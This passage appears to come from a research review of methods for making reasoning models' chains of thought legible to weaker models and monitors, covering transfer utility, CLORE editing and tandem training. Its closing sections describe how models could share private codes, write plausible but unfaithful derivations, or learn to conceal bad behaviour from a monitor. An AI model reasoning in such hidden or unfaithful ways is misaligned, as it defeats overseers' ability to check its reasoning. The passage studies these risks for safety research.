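Neither tandem study used a predictive reward, but the method would be easy to adapt to one. A frozen junior could write some of the words in each thought, and the reward could still be the log-probability of the text that follows. Generation is slower, because two models have to run at every token. Jiao and colleagues generated text at about half the usual rate and needed 9.4 hours to reach their chosen version, compared with 7.8 hours for GRPO.

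### Measuring how much a weaker model gains

Researchers can also use a small model to measure readability after training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* does this with a measure called transfer utility. The study gives a small model the opening part of each thought that led to a correct answer and asks it to finish the problem. The score is the small model's accuracy averaged over many cutoff points, from the first few steps to the whole thought. The study scored 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, graduate science questions and law school logic puzzles, with two small models as readers.

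Models that solved more problems tended to write thoughts that helped the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81% but came 11th of 12 on transfer utility. However, the four most accurate models came 11th, 9th, 1st and 3rd on transfer utility, so an accurate model can still write useful thoughts.

The length of the thoughts mattered more than accuracy in helping the small models. Longer thoughts helped more, with a correlation of 0.68, presumably because they skip fewer steps. Magistral Small, which Mistral trained to think in the user's language, wrote some of the shortest thoughts and came last, so ordinary language is not enough for a weaker reader to benefit.

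The researchers also tested whether these thoughts are easier to monitor. They had small models judge whether each thought was correct, then measured how often the thoughts the models flagged as wrong were in fact wrong. On maths problems with planted errors, this precision correlated strongly with transfer utility across the 12 models (0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length). On the science questions, the correlation disappeared after adjusting for length. A small monitor can check a sum by redoing it, but it can't check a chemistry fact it never learned, even when the thought states it clearly.

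The researchers suggest using transfer utility as a reward. This would probably make thoughts longer, but most developers want them shorter.

### Editing thoughts during training

A penalty on length treats useful and useless steps alike. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also optimises the content of the thoughts. During training, every correct solution goes to an editor model, Qwen3-4B, which may only delete text. It removes repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything after the solution is complete. Training then reinforces the edited version.

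A second term, with a small weight, keeps the model from moving too far from its own writing. Wu and colleagues introduce it as a preference for the edited version, but in their formula and appendix it pulls the model towards the original. Their ablation is consistent with the formula, since responses were shortest when they removed the term.

In one published example, a model adding up a long series of numbers broke into corrupted program code mixed with Chinese fragments and people's names, then wrote a clean program and got the right answer. The editor deleted the corrupted part and kept the clean program, which computes the answer by itself, so the garbled text probably had no effect on the result. The editor works only on correct solutions, so it doesn't remove nonsense from wrong ones, such as another published response that mixed English, Korean, Russian and Chinese in a single sentence.

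In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding the method to GRPO made responses 15% to 29% shorter on five maths benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2 points on three of them and fell by 0.9 and 2.1 points on the other two. Adding the method to DAPO never raised accuracy, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 33.7% to 30.0%. Several commercial models judged that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, produced less illegible text with the edited training, but Wu and colleagues didn't examine whether a weaker model could follow the shorter thoughts.

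The editor can also remove steps that a reader needs. Wu and colleagues keep an edit only if the final answer is still correct. This check can't detect a missing step, because deleting a step from the middle of a finished solution doesn't change the answer at the end.

### Readable to whom, and readable about what

Each method makes thoughts suit a particular reader, and leaves room for a different kind of failure.

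| Method | Who reads the thought | Does the reader change? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian training | The writer itself, without the question | Yes | Writer and reader share a private code |
| Prover-verifier game | A weaker verifier | Yes | The verifier misses errors it can't check |
| Tandem training | A frozen, usually weaker co-writer | No | People can't follow what the junior can |
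| CLORE | A frozen editor | No | Steps that a reader needs go missing |

A thought that another model can read may still be unreadable to people. In West and colleagues' experiments, a senior that began in English ended up writing Serbian, which worked perfectly for its junior but would not for someone who reads only English. In Zhu and colleagues' study, models answered questions accurately from compressed text that university students struggled with. Jiao and colleagues suggest pairing the senior with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but note that nobody has good models of this kind for general use. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

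A readable thought may also be unfaithful. Markovian training guarantees that the thought contains enough to produce the answer, but Viteri and colleagues point out that the model could still work out the answer while reading the question, then write a plausible derivation. Tandem training has a similar weakness. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior, because the models can correct each other's errors or reason partly independently.

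Editing could make thoughts less faithful. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model solved a problem about logarithms correctly, then checked the result with a program. The check failed because of a rounding error, and the model spent about 2,000 characters looking for the cause. The editor deleted both the check and the search. Training on such edits may teach a model to stop making pointless checks, or it may teach it to leave its doubts out of the thought, and the shorter text would look the same either way. Rewarding thoughts for passing a monitor carries a greater risk, because it can teach a model to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Tandem training doesn't grade the thought, since the junior model only continues it and a program scores the final answer.
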